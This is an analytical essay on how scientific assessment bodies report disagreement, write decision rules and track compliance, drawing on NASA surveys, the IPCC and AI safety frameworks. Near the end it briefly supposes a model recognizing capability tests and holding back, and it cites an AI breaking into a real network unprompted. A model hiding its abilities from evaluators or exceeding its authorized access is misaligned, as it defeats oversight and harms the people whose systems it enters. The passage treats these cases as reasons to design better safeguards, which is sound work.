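They wanted the Academies to publish the panel reports anyway, because these contain the fullest explanation of why the panels favored each project. They suggested labeling every page "For Reference Only" and having panels call their choices "priorities," leaving the word "recommendations" to the committee. The label would help a congressional aide who didn't know which document counted, but it would do less to stop an advocate who did know from citing the panel report anyway. The committee would guard against that better by explaining why it departed from a panel's priorities wherever it did so.

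A committee should also explain why it rejected a well-known project. The Space Interferometry Mission would have measured the positions of stars precisely enough for astronomers to detect planets from the slight wobble they cause in their stars. Earlier surveys had endorsed it, and NASA had worked on it for more than a decade. According to the National Academies, the 2010 committee considered the mission and agreed not to make it a priority.

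If a survey doesn't mention a project that an earlier survey endorsed, the project's supporters can claim that the committee never properly considered it, and the agency can't tell whether the endorsement still holds. If the survey explains why the project lost, supporters also learn what would have to change before the next survey. A mission that lost because of its cost may return in a cheaper form, but one that lost because a telescope on the ground can do the same work probably shouldn't.

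The 2015 reviewers found "no evidence of widespread dissatisfaction" with how surveys set priorities. Nobody at the 2012 workshop, or in later communication with the reviewers, had called the results arbitrary or blamed them on who happened to sit on the committee. But NASA's science directorate had requested and paid for both the workshop and the review, and few people from other agencies were able to attend the workshop. Of the 12 people the National Academies thank by name for advice on the review, six worked for NASA and two for the National Science Foundation. The others came from a House committee, the White House budget office, the American Astronomical Society and an engineering firm.

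Most of these people use decadal surveys in their work and benefit when a field agrees. Scientists whose projects lost would be better sources, though they might hesitate to complain to a committee of their field's leaders. Scientific associations supported each survey, so the reviewers are probably right that most scientists accept the results, but their evidence can't show how many of the scientists whose projects lost kept quiet. The Academies could find out cheaply by sending an anonymous questionnaire to everyone who submitted a white paper.

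### What a consensus can hide

The best-known criticism of consensus in a scientific assessment concerns the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. Some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had begun to flow faster into the sea, but the panel could not agree on how much further acceleration would add, so it left that out of the range. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the oceans by several meters, and a city that planned its sea walls from the published range would have ignored the worst case. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued that the drive for agreement had led the panel to play down the uncertainty that mattered most.

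Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, proposed a broader explanation in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013). They argued that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so tend to prefer the less dramatic of two defensible estimates, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama." Their examples included the West Antarctic ice sheet and Arctic ozone loss.

The IPCC had a good reply about sea level. It had stated that its range excluded faster ice flow and that it could not rule out a larger rise. Anyone who read past the headline figure could see this warning, though many readers don't read that far. Dang says that the observed rise later ran well above the projection, but nobody can test a range for the 2090s yet.

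Some evidence also counts against a general habit of understatement. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that assessments sometimes overpredict, and the IPCC's 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the panel later admitted was unfounded. It's safer to conclude that consensus tends to remove whatever participants can't agree on. In climate science that has often been the more alarming estimates, but in another field it could be the more reassuring ones.

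A more practical objection is that public disagreement weakens support for action. Dang cites research by Aklin and Urpelainen, who found that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. People who want to delay regulation know how to exploit this effect. But if scientists hide their disagreement, opponents who discover it can accuse them of a cover-up.

Dang wants groups that can't agree to publish a minority report alongside the majority's. She compares this to the US Supreme Court, where a strong dissent can make the author of the majority opinion argue more carefully. The comparison has limits, since justices have life tenure and risk little by dissenting. Her example from psychology is more relevant, and suggests that the right to dissent can improve a report even when nobody uses it. Researchers from 21 laboratories, both believers and skeptics, tested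 whether facial expressions affect emotions. They agreed in advance that anyone could publish a dissent with the results. Nobody did, because they addressed every disagreement in the main text.

In 2021, the IPCC gave a likely range for sea level rise and also included the kind of higher figure it had once left out. It said it could not rule out a rise approaching two meters by 2100 with very high emissions, and it attached low confidence to that figure.

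### The IPCC's terms for uncertainty

"Low confidence" has a specific meaning in an IPCC report. Under guidance from 2010, authors judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they also choose a term from a fixed scale:

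| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

This system separates how likely something is from how strong the evidence for that estimate is. An author can write that an event is unlikely and also warn that the estimate is based on little evidence. The system works best for physical quantities that many research groups have measured or modeled.

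The terms can also hide a dispute. If half the authors put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other half at 30%, they can all accept the word "unlikely" without resolving their disagreement. Adding "low agreement" would show that they disagreed, but not by how much or why. Readers also misunderstand the terms. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the IPCC intended, and recommended printing the numbers next to the terms.

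### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The 2024 interim edition included a section for differing views. Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel used it to object that the report's language could make the outlook seem bleak no matter what anyone did. The objection came close to a signed dissent, although it concerned tone more than a particular finding.

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described disagreement in its text. Its summary said that expert opinion varied greatly on whether people would lose control of AI within the next several years. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance of happening but deserved attention because it would be so severe. A government could learn from this that the experts were divided, but not how many held each view, what probability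 "likely" meant, or which evidence might settle the matter.

Bengio and colleagues added more specific scenarios and forecasts to the 2026 edition to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Their summary describes three plausible paths for AI progress until 2030, in which it slows or levels off, continues at recent rates, or accelerates dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The summary gives no probabilities for these paths, so a minister who expects a plateau and one who expects rapid acceleration could both cite it in support.

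The 2026 edition also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. This is honest for a text with so many contributors, but it means readers can't tell who would defend a particular sentence, whereas every member of an Academies committee has at least signed off on the whole report. The writers incorporate reviewers' feedback "where appropriate," so an adviser whose objection they reject may have no way to record it in the text.

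### When experts disagree about the largest risks

The astronomers who disagreed about the Space Interferometry Mission at least agreed on roughly what it would do. AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are a remote possibility or a serious danger, and discussion doesn't reliably bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week exchange between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical skeptic put it at about 0.1%. Informed people can therefore discuss the question for weeks and still give probabilities that differ by more than a factor of 100. The figures don't show how opinion divides among experts as a whole, because the organizers chose participants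 who disagreed, and the views predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

An average can't represent a group like this. Suppose that ten members of an assessment panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and ten put it at 30%. The average is

½ × 1% + ½ × 30% = 15.5%.

Nobody on the panel believes this figure or anything close to it. Another common method, the geometric mean, gives about 5.5%, which nobody believes either. The median is no better, because adding a 21st member would move it to either 1% or 30%, depending on which camp the new member joined, so whoever appointed that member would determine the headline figure.

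A government that had to make a single irreversible choice today, and thought each camp equally likely to be right, could still reasonably act on the average of 15.5%. But most governments can learn more and choose again, and to do that they need to know what each camp expects to happen.

Imagine an expensive safeguard that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 20%. On the average, the government would reject it. Now suppose the worried camp thinks there is a 60% chance that a particular warning sign will appear within two years, while the skeptics think there is a 10% chance. If the sign appears, the government should give the worried camp six times as much weight as the skeptics. Assuming each camp's estimate of the catastrophe stays the same, the combined risk becomes

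6/7 × 30% + 1/7 × 1% ≈ 26%,

and the safeguard is worth buying. If two years pass without the sign, the weights become 4/13 and 9/13, and the combined risk falls to about 10%.

A panel whose members all said 15.5% and expected the same things to happen would have the same average. Its government would have no reason to watch for the sign, because seeing it would not favor one view over another. If the divided panel published only its average, readers would not learn what evidence could show that one camp was wrong, which is the most useful thing the panel knew.

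### Dissents, distributions and separate reports

A signed dissent lets readers see who disagrees and why. In AI, readers may want to know whether a dissenter depends on a developer for funding or access. But signing exposes junior researchers to pressure from employers, governments and senior colleagues. The format is also designed for panels where a few members disagree with the majority. When a panel splits evenly, calling one half the dissenters gives the other half undue authority.

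A distribution of every member's estimate shows whether there are two camps or a smooth spread, and members can give their figures anonymously. But it doesn't explain why people disagree, and it depends on who was invited. If ten members all estimate 30% but learned their views from the same few papers, their estimates are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Members must also answer the same question, because someone who counts only human extinction as a catastrophe will give a lower figure than someone who includes a lasting loss of human control.

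Separate panel reports have room for the fullest reasoning, but they are expensive to produce and easy to quote selectively. Panels organized by subject, as in a survey, would not help much with this kind of disagreement, because panels on cyberattacks and loss of control could each contain both camps and hide the dispute by reporting only a consensus. Assessment organizers could instead ask the two camps to write separate reports from the same evidence. That might harden their positions, since people who have published a case tend to defend it.

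An AI assessment can rely on ordinary consensus for most of its findings, but for the few largest risks it should report the distribution of its authors' estimates along with written reasons. The secretariat would agree on exact wording for each question and collect every author's estimate privately before the group discussed it, so that nobody could follow the chair. It would collect the estimates again after the discussion and publish both sets without names. Each side would then write a page or two explaining its reasons and what evidence would change its mind. These pages should appear in the main text, and the summary should give both views equal prominence, unlike the footnote in the Europa report. Authors who thought the writers had misrepresented them could still publish a signed dissent under rules like the Academies'.

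With a published distribution, an official could check how many of the authors agree with a figure that a lobbyist quotes, and read the reply from those who disagree. Lobbyists would still quote whichever figure suited them. A developer might cite the 1% and a campaign group the 30%, but they can already find an expert to support almost any number.

Someone would also have to decide which views deserve space. Limiting that space to the assessment's authors would keep out most fringe claims, but it would also exclude any serious camp not represented among them. The Academies require dissenters to keep to the subject and describe opponents accurately, and the same rule would help with the remaining fringe claims.

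None of this needs a shared budget or a ranking of policies. Even the UN panel, which isn't allowed to prescribe policy, could publish a table of estimates, because the table wouldn't include recommendations.

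## Decision rules for changed conditions

A panel that has written down what evidence would change its mind can also say what should happen if that evidence appears. Survey committees do this with decision rules, which are if-then instructions for changing the survey's priorities.

### Why surveys write rules

A survey committee disbands soon after it publishes, but agencies use its plan for ten years. The committee works from early designs and uncertain budgets, so NASA will probably have to change the plan. By then, NASA can't ask the members what they would rather give up.

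Sponsors first requested decision rules for the 2010 astronomy survey, although Earth scientists had written a few in 2007 without being asked. According to the National Academies, rules became more prominent because agencies could not afford the programs that the surveys recommended. Writing rules also tests a ranking, because committee members who have to choose what to cut first may find that they meant different things by "top priority."

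A usable rule has a clear trigger, a named action and an owner with the power to carry it out. The Academies' 2015 reviewers addressed the trigger and action by asking for plain if-then wording, with all the rules in one labeled section that the midterm assessment could revisit. They also advised committees to leave disasters such as a failed mission to the agency and its advisers. But they did not ask committees to name an owner, and a rule in the next planetary survey about its most expensive mission later failed because the rule's owner lacked the power to act.

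### How the early rules worked

The 2007 Earth science committee recommended that the agencies delay later missions if a mission's cost grew by about 10% during development, and cancel any mission that overran "substantially." Only the first rule gives a number, so a manager whose mission was 25% over budget could argue for either response. If the whole budget fell short, the agencies were to drop individual missions but keep some coverage of every scientific theme.

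Under another of the astronomers' rules, the second-ranked mid-size space mission in their 2010 survey was to go ahead only if telescopes first detected a faint pattern that the universe's rapid early expansion had left in its oldest light. In March 2014, a team with a telescope at the South Pole announced that it had found the pattern. Within a year, a joint analysis with scientists from Europe's Planck satellite showed that dust in our own galaxy could explain most of the signal. NASA had not started the mission, so the false alarm did little harm. But a rule like this should specify who has to confirm the discovery and how long the agency should wait for them.

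The 2011 planetary committee told NASA to shrink or delay its largest missions, the flagships, before cutting smaller ones, and to protect research grants and technology. NASA did shrink the Europa mission. But *A billion dollars short* (Kiraly and Dreier, 2024), a progress report for the Planetary Society, an advocacy group, says that budget cuts after 2011 also slowed the smaller missions, which teams compete to build.

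The 2013 solar and space physics committee had seen those cuts coming and put its rules in order:

1. Shrink or delay the larger missions in two existing programs.
2. If that isn't enough, scale back the planned increase in small missions, but keep launching them at the current rate.
3. If NASA needs still more savings, delay the planned increase for research, but keep research funding at its current level.

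The list puts cuts in reverse order of the committee's priorities, ending with the research package, its top new recommendation. By fiscal year 2015, the third rule was in force. The rules worked in that NASA knew what to give up and in what order. But within about two years the cuts had reached the research package, and there was no fourth rule to cover further cuts.

The Academies noted in 2015 that agencies had used only the rules for bad news. Committees also need rules for good news, such as an unexpected budget increase, which can otherwise go to whoever has a proposal ready. Kiraly and Dreier found, for example, that NASA's yearly planetary budget grew from just over $1.2 billion to $3.1 billion during the decade covered by the 2011 survey.

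### Mars Sample Return

The next planetary survey, the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), first appeared in April 2022. Its top priority was to finish Mars Sample Return. NASA's Perseverance rover was already collecting rock on Mars. Under the plan, a second spacecraft would land nearby and launch the samples into Mars orbit, and a European spacecraft would bring them to Earth. Scientists could then look for signs of ancient life in them.

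The committee worried that the mission would leave too little money for everything else, so it wrote a rule with two triggers. The first was a total cost at least 20% above the expected $5.3 billion, or about $6.4 billion. The second was a share of more than about 35% of NASA's planetary budget in any one year, the top of the 25% to 35% range that Mars missions had roughly taken for three decades. If the mission crossed either limit, NASA was to work with the White House and Congress to get more money for it.

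NASA had usually handled overruns by simplifying the mission, launching later or postponing the next big project. Physics Today's *Concerns grow over Mars Sample Return mission* explains why the first two would be hard here. The design had little to trim, and the survey committee had asked NASA not to change the mission's scope. Reviewers in 2020 had called 2028 the last workable launch date, and the committee had warned that delay would raise the cost. It thought further cuts to other Mars work couldn't make up the difference, which left extra money as the only remedy.

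NASA, which owned the rule, did not expect to be able to carry out the remedy. Before the mission crossed either limit, NASA (2022) wrote in its formal reply to the survey that after a large overrun "a budget augmentation is unlikely" and that it would probably have to cut other missions instead.

It was also unclear who would announce that the cost had exceeded the limit. SpaceNews reported that NASA had not published the $5.3 billion figure before the survey did. When scientists later asked for a rough update at a public meeting, program director Jeff Gramling declined because the agency was still working on it. NASA did not plan to set a formal cost baseline until a review in March 2024, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024).

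In September 2023, an independent review provided the missing cost estimate, which allowed the cost trigger to work. The review found that the mission could cost $11 billion and that the plan was unworkable, according to Scientific American's summary. At that price, the overrun would be $5.7 billion, more than five times the committee's limit on cost growth.

The budget-share trigger would have been much less useful. By August 2024 NASA had slowed the work while it looked for a cheaper design, and its spending plans gave the mission about $1.3 billion from 2023 to 2029. By Kiraly and Dreier's figures, that is about 6.5% of the planetary budget for those years. An agency can stay below a yearly spending limit by stretching out a project, even while the project's total cost doubles.

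Congress did not provide the extra money. In 2023, Senate appropriators had proposed a rival rule that used the same $5.3 billion figure. Physics Today's *NASA scrambles to find viable path for Mars Sample Return* reported that, under the proposal, if NASA could not meet that figure, it would have to offer ways to shrink or rework the mission, or "face mission cancellation." The harm the survey committee had feared was also under way. The American Institute of Physics's policy news reported that NASA had already put off requests for other projects, including a telescope to find dangerous asteroids, because it favored the mission.

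In January 2025, NASA's departing administrator left the next administration a choice of two cheaper options. That May, the White House proposed ending the program instead. In budget text reproduced by Hill Heat (2025), it called the mission "grossly overbudget" and said that astronauts on Mars would achieve its goals. House appropriators tried to keep funding the program, but the final agreement, published on 6 January 2026, "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program," as quoted in Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. The president signed the bill on 23 January. Congress still gave NASA $110 million for future Mars missions and saved several planetary missions that the White House had wanted to cancel, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

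The committee wrote the rule "to ensure the success of this strategic mission," but the field lost the mission, which was its first priority. The rule arguably half succeeded, since the mission did not consume the rest of the program. The prescribed action depended on Congress, which had not agreed to it, and the committee didn't say what to do if Congress refused. A better rule would have added that if no extra money arrived within a year, NASA should stop work on the current design, cap spending on a new one, and start the next mission on the list. The committee may have feared that writing this down would tempt Congress to choose it. Congress canceled the mission anyway, and the scientists had no agreed plan for what to do next.

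The same survey had a separate rule for a shrinking budget, which listed eight cuts for NASA to make in order, starting with delaying the next flagship and ending with cutting research funding. Spending fell low enough to trigger the rule in the first year. Kiraly and Dreier's figures suggest that NASA followed the order only in part. It protected research, but through 2029 it planned to spend about $490 million on the next flagship, a mission to Uranus, compared with $118 million in the survey's basic program. It also planned to spend about $840 million less than that program on its line of small missions, which the committee had wanted to cut only after delaying the flagship. The cuts did not apply to Mars Sample Return because the committee had limited them to new projects.

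### Capability thresholds at Anthropic

AI developers write decision rules for themselves in safety frameworks, where they name capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous and state what they will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

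The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. The first covers help with chemical and biological weapons for people with basic scientific training, and the second covers such help for well-funded teams attempting something new. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work. The fourth covers AI that automates research, especially research on AI itself.

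The company can declare the research threshold met in two ways. Its models may be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic may "observe or expect" that AI progress has doubled its normal pace, plausibly because of automated research. The policy explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, it would fit two such years into one:

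9 × 9 = 81.

Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock-market filing that it had met this threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

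A threshold that can be met by an expectation gives people more time to prepare, and Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before it had to. But an expectation is harder to check than a cost estimate. Outsiders had some evidence, because METR had published its findings on Anthropic's research speed days before the filing. Anthropic still made the decision itself, and it acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

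| | Mars Sample Return rule, 2022 | Anthropic's AI research threshold, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Total cost, or share of a year's planetary budget | Ability to replace research staff, or a doubled pace of AI progress |
| Who declares it met | The committee named nobody | Anthropic |
| What follows | NASA asks for more money | Anthropic carries out its own security and testing plans |
| Who may change the rule | A midterm assessment can reconsider it | Anthropic |

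Once it meets the research threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, and test its models' behavior systematically. It also plans to get better at finding holes in its own safeguards and to have an outside expert review its risk reports. It had finished one of these tasks before the declaration. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October the company had built an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The company compared the system's performance with that of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses.

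None of these steps requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, however, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer whose models reach the research threshold should make a strong case that even attackers backed by a major state could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, but it has promised to follow them where it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

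The new policy avoids the mistake in the Mars rule because Anthropic has promised only what it can do by itself. But these actions are weaker than those it believes the danger calls for. GovAI's analysts thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't keep. That seems right as a judgment of the company, but the policy leaves the public without a rule that requires anyone to take the stronger actions when they become necessary.

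Anthropic can also do more than its rule requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. He also called for laws that would let the government block risky training. Such a law would make someone outside the company responsible for the rule.

Anthropic can also rewrite its rule, whereas NASA could decline to follow the survey's rule but could not change it. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent changes are reasonable when nobody knows the best definition yet, and the company posts marked-up copies so that readers can see what it altered. Still, it revised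 the AI research threshold only months before declaring that it had met it. A reader who compares this year's declaration with last year's policy may be unable to tell how much the technology has changed and how much the definition has.

### An example rule for an AI assessment

Suppose a government has asked a standing assessment to advise it on AI that can break into computer networks. The assessment body could recommend a rule like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

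| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A frontier model completes at least 10 of 20 simulated break-ins to well-defended networks without human help |
| Measurement | The assessment body appoints two outside teams. Each writes its own secret set of 20 break-ins, hard enough that the year's best model so far completes about 6 |
| First action | If either team counts 10 or more, the government's AI institute spends a $10 million reserve on fixing security holes at hospitals and power companies |
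| Second action | If both teams do, government agencies stop buying the model until testers confirm that its safeguards block such attacks |
| Owners | The institute's director for the first action and the head of government purchasing for the second, each with 14 days to act |
| Expiry | After 12 months, unless the government renews the rule with new break-ins |

Both owners can act without asking for money or permission, provided the government sets aside the reserve when it adopts the rule. Neither may change the trigger during a test.

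A false alarm could come from luck. A model no better than the current best has a 30% chance of completing each break-in, so it should complete about 6. If the 20 attempts are independent, its chance of reaching 10 anyway is the sum, for every k from 10 to 20, of

C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20−k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k break-ins out of 20. The sum is about 5%. A model twice as capable, with a 60% chance each time, should complete 12, but has about a 13% chance of falling short of 10. Using two teams changes both kinds of error:

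| What the rule requires | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| One team, working alone, counts 10 or more | 5% | 13% |
| Either of two teams does | 9% | 2% |
| Both teams do | 0.2% | 24% |

The first action uses the middle row because it is cheap and useful even if the alarm is false, since hospitals need better security anyway. The second action uses the bottom row because it could make a developer lose a large customer. The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of models tested. If the teams tested 12 models in a year, none better than the current best, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 69% for the first action and 3% for the second. The government should therefore expect to spend the reserve in most years and keep it small enough that this is acceptable.

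The more serious danger is a missed signal. The 2% figure assumes that the two teams make independent mistakes. If a model recognizes both tests and holds back, both teams will miss the signal, and adding a third team would not help much. The rule therefore needs a second trigger that does not depend on tests. A confirmed case of a model breaking into a real network without being instructed to should start the first action, regardless of test scores. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have qualified.

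A developer might refuse to let the teams test its model. Under the rule, a missing or undetermined result should count as 10 for the first action, and agencies should not buy a model that nobody has tested. A developer with few government customers could accept that, so the rule would put little pressure on it unless the law also required access.

The institute's director might also refuse to act, perhaps because a minister doesn't want to alarm the public or offend a national company. To make this harder, the rule could require the treasury to release the reserve on the fifteenth day unless the director had published written reasons for stopping it. Ministers could still cancel the rule, just as Congress could always cancel a Mars mission. But they would have to take away money already set aside for hospitals, whereas NASA had to persuade Congress to add money after the bad news arrived.

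If no model has completed more than 6 break-ins and no real attack has occurred by the expiry date at the end of the year, the government could release the reserve for the next measure on its list.

An international panel has no reserve to spend and buys no models, so it could adopt only a rule for its own conduct. The UN panel, for example, could promise to publish a brief within 30 days if two independent teams reported such a jump in capability. The brief would include any objections from the panel's members, and the panel could publish it without anyone's permission.

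## Tracking whether past recommendations were carried out

A sponsor can accept a recommendation and then carry out only part of it, or do something that only resembles it. Midterm assessments should catch this. In these assessments, it is easy to tell whether NASA is building a spacecraft, but it has been much harder to find out whether it spent more on research grants.

### What the reviewers are asked

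In the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, Congress required the National Academies to review each of NASA's science divisions every five years. According to the Academies, the first round covered astronomy and planetary science in 2007, solar and space physics in 2009, and Earth science in 2012.

The National Academies' *Visions into Voyages for Planetary Science in the Decade 2013-2022* (2018) is a typical later example. The reviewers had to judge how well NASA's program matched the 2011 planetary survey and whether the program was still balanced. Slides from the National Academies list more specific questions, such as whether the Mars rover and the Europa spacecraft were consistent with the survey's advice, and whether either was putting the rest of the program at risk.

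The reviewers could not change the survey's scientific priorities or its choice of missions. They could only advise NASA on how to take new discoveries into account and apply the decision rules for the rest of the decade. This limit protects the survey. If a midterm committee could change the ranking, every team whose mission had lost would get a second chance after five years, and NASA would hesitate to start anything expensive in the meantime. But reviewers who think a priority is out of date can do little more than hint at it.

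The reviewers could assess the large missions fairly easily. By 2018 NASA was building the Mars rover for about $2.5 billion, the survey's limit. NASA's planetary budget for 2013 to 2022 looked likely to total $17.1 billion, close to the $17.6 billion the survey committee had assumed.

Two of the first four midterm committees gave NASA letter grades, including the planetary committee, whose report was titled *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*. A grade reaches people who won't read a long review. But the National Academies warned in 2015 that grades could have unintended effects. Two seem plausible. A low grade doesn't distinguish an agency that ignored good advice from one that never got the money to follow it. A budget official looking for savings could also treat a D as a reason to cut a program when the reviewers meant that it needed more support.

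The National Academies say the astronomy midterm review now in progress will cover both the scientific priorities and the investments set out in the survey for the 2020s. The 6-meter space telescope is still many years from launch, so the reviewers can check only whether NASA is developing the technology for it as the survey committee asked.

Unfinished projects don't pass automatically from one survey to the next. The 2010 astronomy committee had to rank them again against new ideas. In planetary science, the 2011 committee ranked a mission to Uranus third among large missions, and NASA did not start it. The next committee reconsidered it and made it the top choice for a new large mission. Both planetary committees also asked for more research money, but the second had to work out what had happened to the original request before repeating it.

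### A spending target without a definition

NASA's research and analysis grants pay planetary scientists to interpret spacecraft data and to do laboratory work, fieldwork and theory. The 2011 survey committee asked NASA to raise this spending by 5% above its fiscal 2011 level, then by 1.5% above inflation each year, and to distribute the money as many small grants. The committee specified the size and timing of the increases but did not list the programs that counted as research and analysis. Sykes (2021) wrote that "it was just assumed everyone knew" in *Understanding Planetary R&A*, a presentation to the next survey's committee.

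NASA spreads these grants across its budgets for research, lunar exploration, Mars and particular classes of mission, and it sometimes moves or merges programs. According to Sykes, when the midterm reviewers challenged NASA on its spending, it submitted three very different funding profiles, dated May 2017, November 2017 and 2018.

The reviewers relied on spending figures that NASA's analysts compiled by searching grants and contracts for keywords. If a grant had several keywords, the analysts divided its money equally among them. The reviewers did not have the list of keywords or access to NASA's accounts. They reported that spending had risen 32% since 2011, well above the recommended level, although the amounts in their table give an increase of 37%. In *NASA Planetary Science Program Remains on Track, Report Finds*, NASA's Lori Glaze also said that the agency had kept research funding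 at recommended levels.

Three years later, Glaze was running the planetary division and gave the next survey committee figures that point the other way:

| | Fiscal 2011 | Fiscal 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword count, for the 2018 midterm | $162.5 million | $222.6 million | up 37% |
| Division's figures, for the 2022 survey | $208 million | $197 million | down 5% |
| What the 2011 survey recommended, starting from the keyword count | $162.5 million | $189.4 million | up 17% |

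NASA's two counts cover different sets of programs, so both may be accurate, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the agency followed the advice. In a third count, Sykes included only openly competed grants for basic research and the analysis of mission data. He rated NASA's compliance "POOR," at about two-thirds of the recommended level.

The midterm reviewers knew that their count was unreliable because NASA did not track spending in the survey's categories. They urged the next survey committee to be "unambiguous" about which programs it meant. They still concluded that NASA was largely following or exceeding the recommendation, though it would have been safer to say that nobody could tell whether it was.

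### The 10% target and NASA's reply

The 2022 survey committee took much of this advice. It found that there was still no standard definition of research and analysis, and that the confusion had led some scientists to suspect NASA of hiding the figures. According to the National Academies, the openly competed programs mattered most for the health of the field, and the committee listed 28 of them. Its definition left out money for members of mission science teams and for NASA's own staff scientists. The definition was still flawed, because the committee included a program for scientists working on the VIPER lunar rover in its table but cited the same program in the text as an example of what it excluded.

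The committee asked NASA to spend at least 10% of its planetary budget on research and analysis by the middle of the decade. The share had fallen from 14% in 2010 to about 8% planned for 2023, mainly because mission spending had grown much faster. At the 2023 budget of $3.2 billion, reaching 10% would take at least another $70 million a year.

The committee also considered the selection rate, the share of proposals that NASA funds. The rate had dropped to about 20%, and the committee thought 30% would be healthier. But it decided against making the selection rate the target, because better odds would lead scientists to submit more proposals, and NASA would then need still more money to keep the rate up.

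The 10% covered all research and analysis, including programs not open to competition, but the committee wanted the increase to go to the openly competed programs. It also asked for an independent group to check progress at mid-decade.

NASA agreed in 2022 that it needed consistent definitions, but it supplied its own. It defined its "Planetary Research Program" as everything in the research budget plus the research it pays for from mission budgets. NASA said it "partially concurs" with the 10% target and would keep working to increase the budget of this whole program, not just the openly competed part. It did not commit to the percentage or the date in its reply.

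NASA's broad total is probably close to what the survey committee meant to count toward the 10%. The more important change was in who would get the extra money. Under NASA's version, more money for its own scientists would count as progress even if grants to outside scientists did not increase.

Congress gave the target some support that August with a law telling NASA to pursue a goal of spending at least 10% of the budgets of its relevant science divisions on research and analysis by fiscal 2025.

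### What Sykes found in NASA's records

In 2024, Kiraly and Dreier thought that research funding was growing in line with the survey's recommendations. But Sykes (2026), in *An Investigative Report on the Funding of NASA Planetary Research and Analysis*, found that NASA had kept funding roughly flat from fiscal 2011 to 2025, while inflation reduced its value by more than 30%. He compiled program budgets from freedom-of-information requests, the president's budget requests and other government sources, and posted the figures in a spreadsheet.

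Sykes is a senior scientist at the Planetary Science Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers compete for these grants, and he used to run it. He therefore has a stake in the answer, but others can check his arithmetic, which they could not do with the keyword count. His narrower definition is a larger problem. It leaves out instrument development and, in his main count, programs for scientists who join missions already under way, both of which the survey committee included. The committee's broader figures showed funding roughly keeping up with inflation from 2010 to 2023. Sykes's report is good evidence that grants for basic research and data analysis have lost value, but it doesn't directly show how far NASA is from the 10% target.

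More worryingly, Sykes wrote later that month that NASA had spent less than half of its fiscal 2025 budget for these programs by 30 June 2026, in a note reproduced in *FY 2025 NASA Planetary Research And Analysis Funding Cut* (Cowing, 2026). NASA normally has two years to commit a year's science money, so it could still have committed some of the rest by the end of September. Sykes added that NASA was paying for every year of a grant upfront, which he expected to cut the number of new awards by two-thirds. That effect should fade because NASA will owe nothing on those grants in later years, but that will be little help to young scientists who need a grant now.

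### NASA's case for another measure

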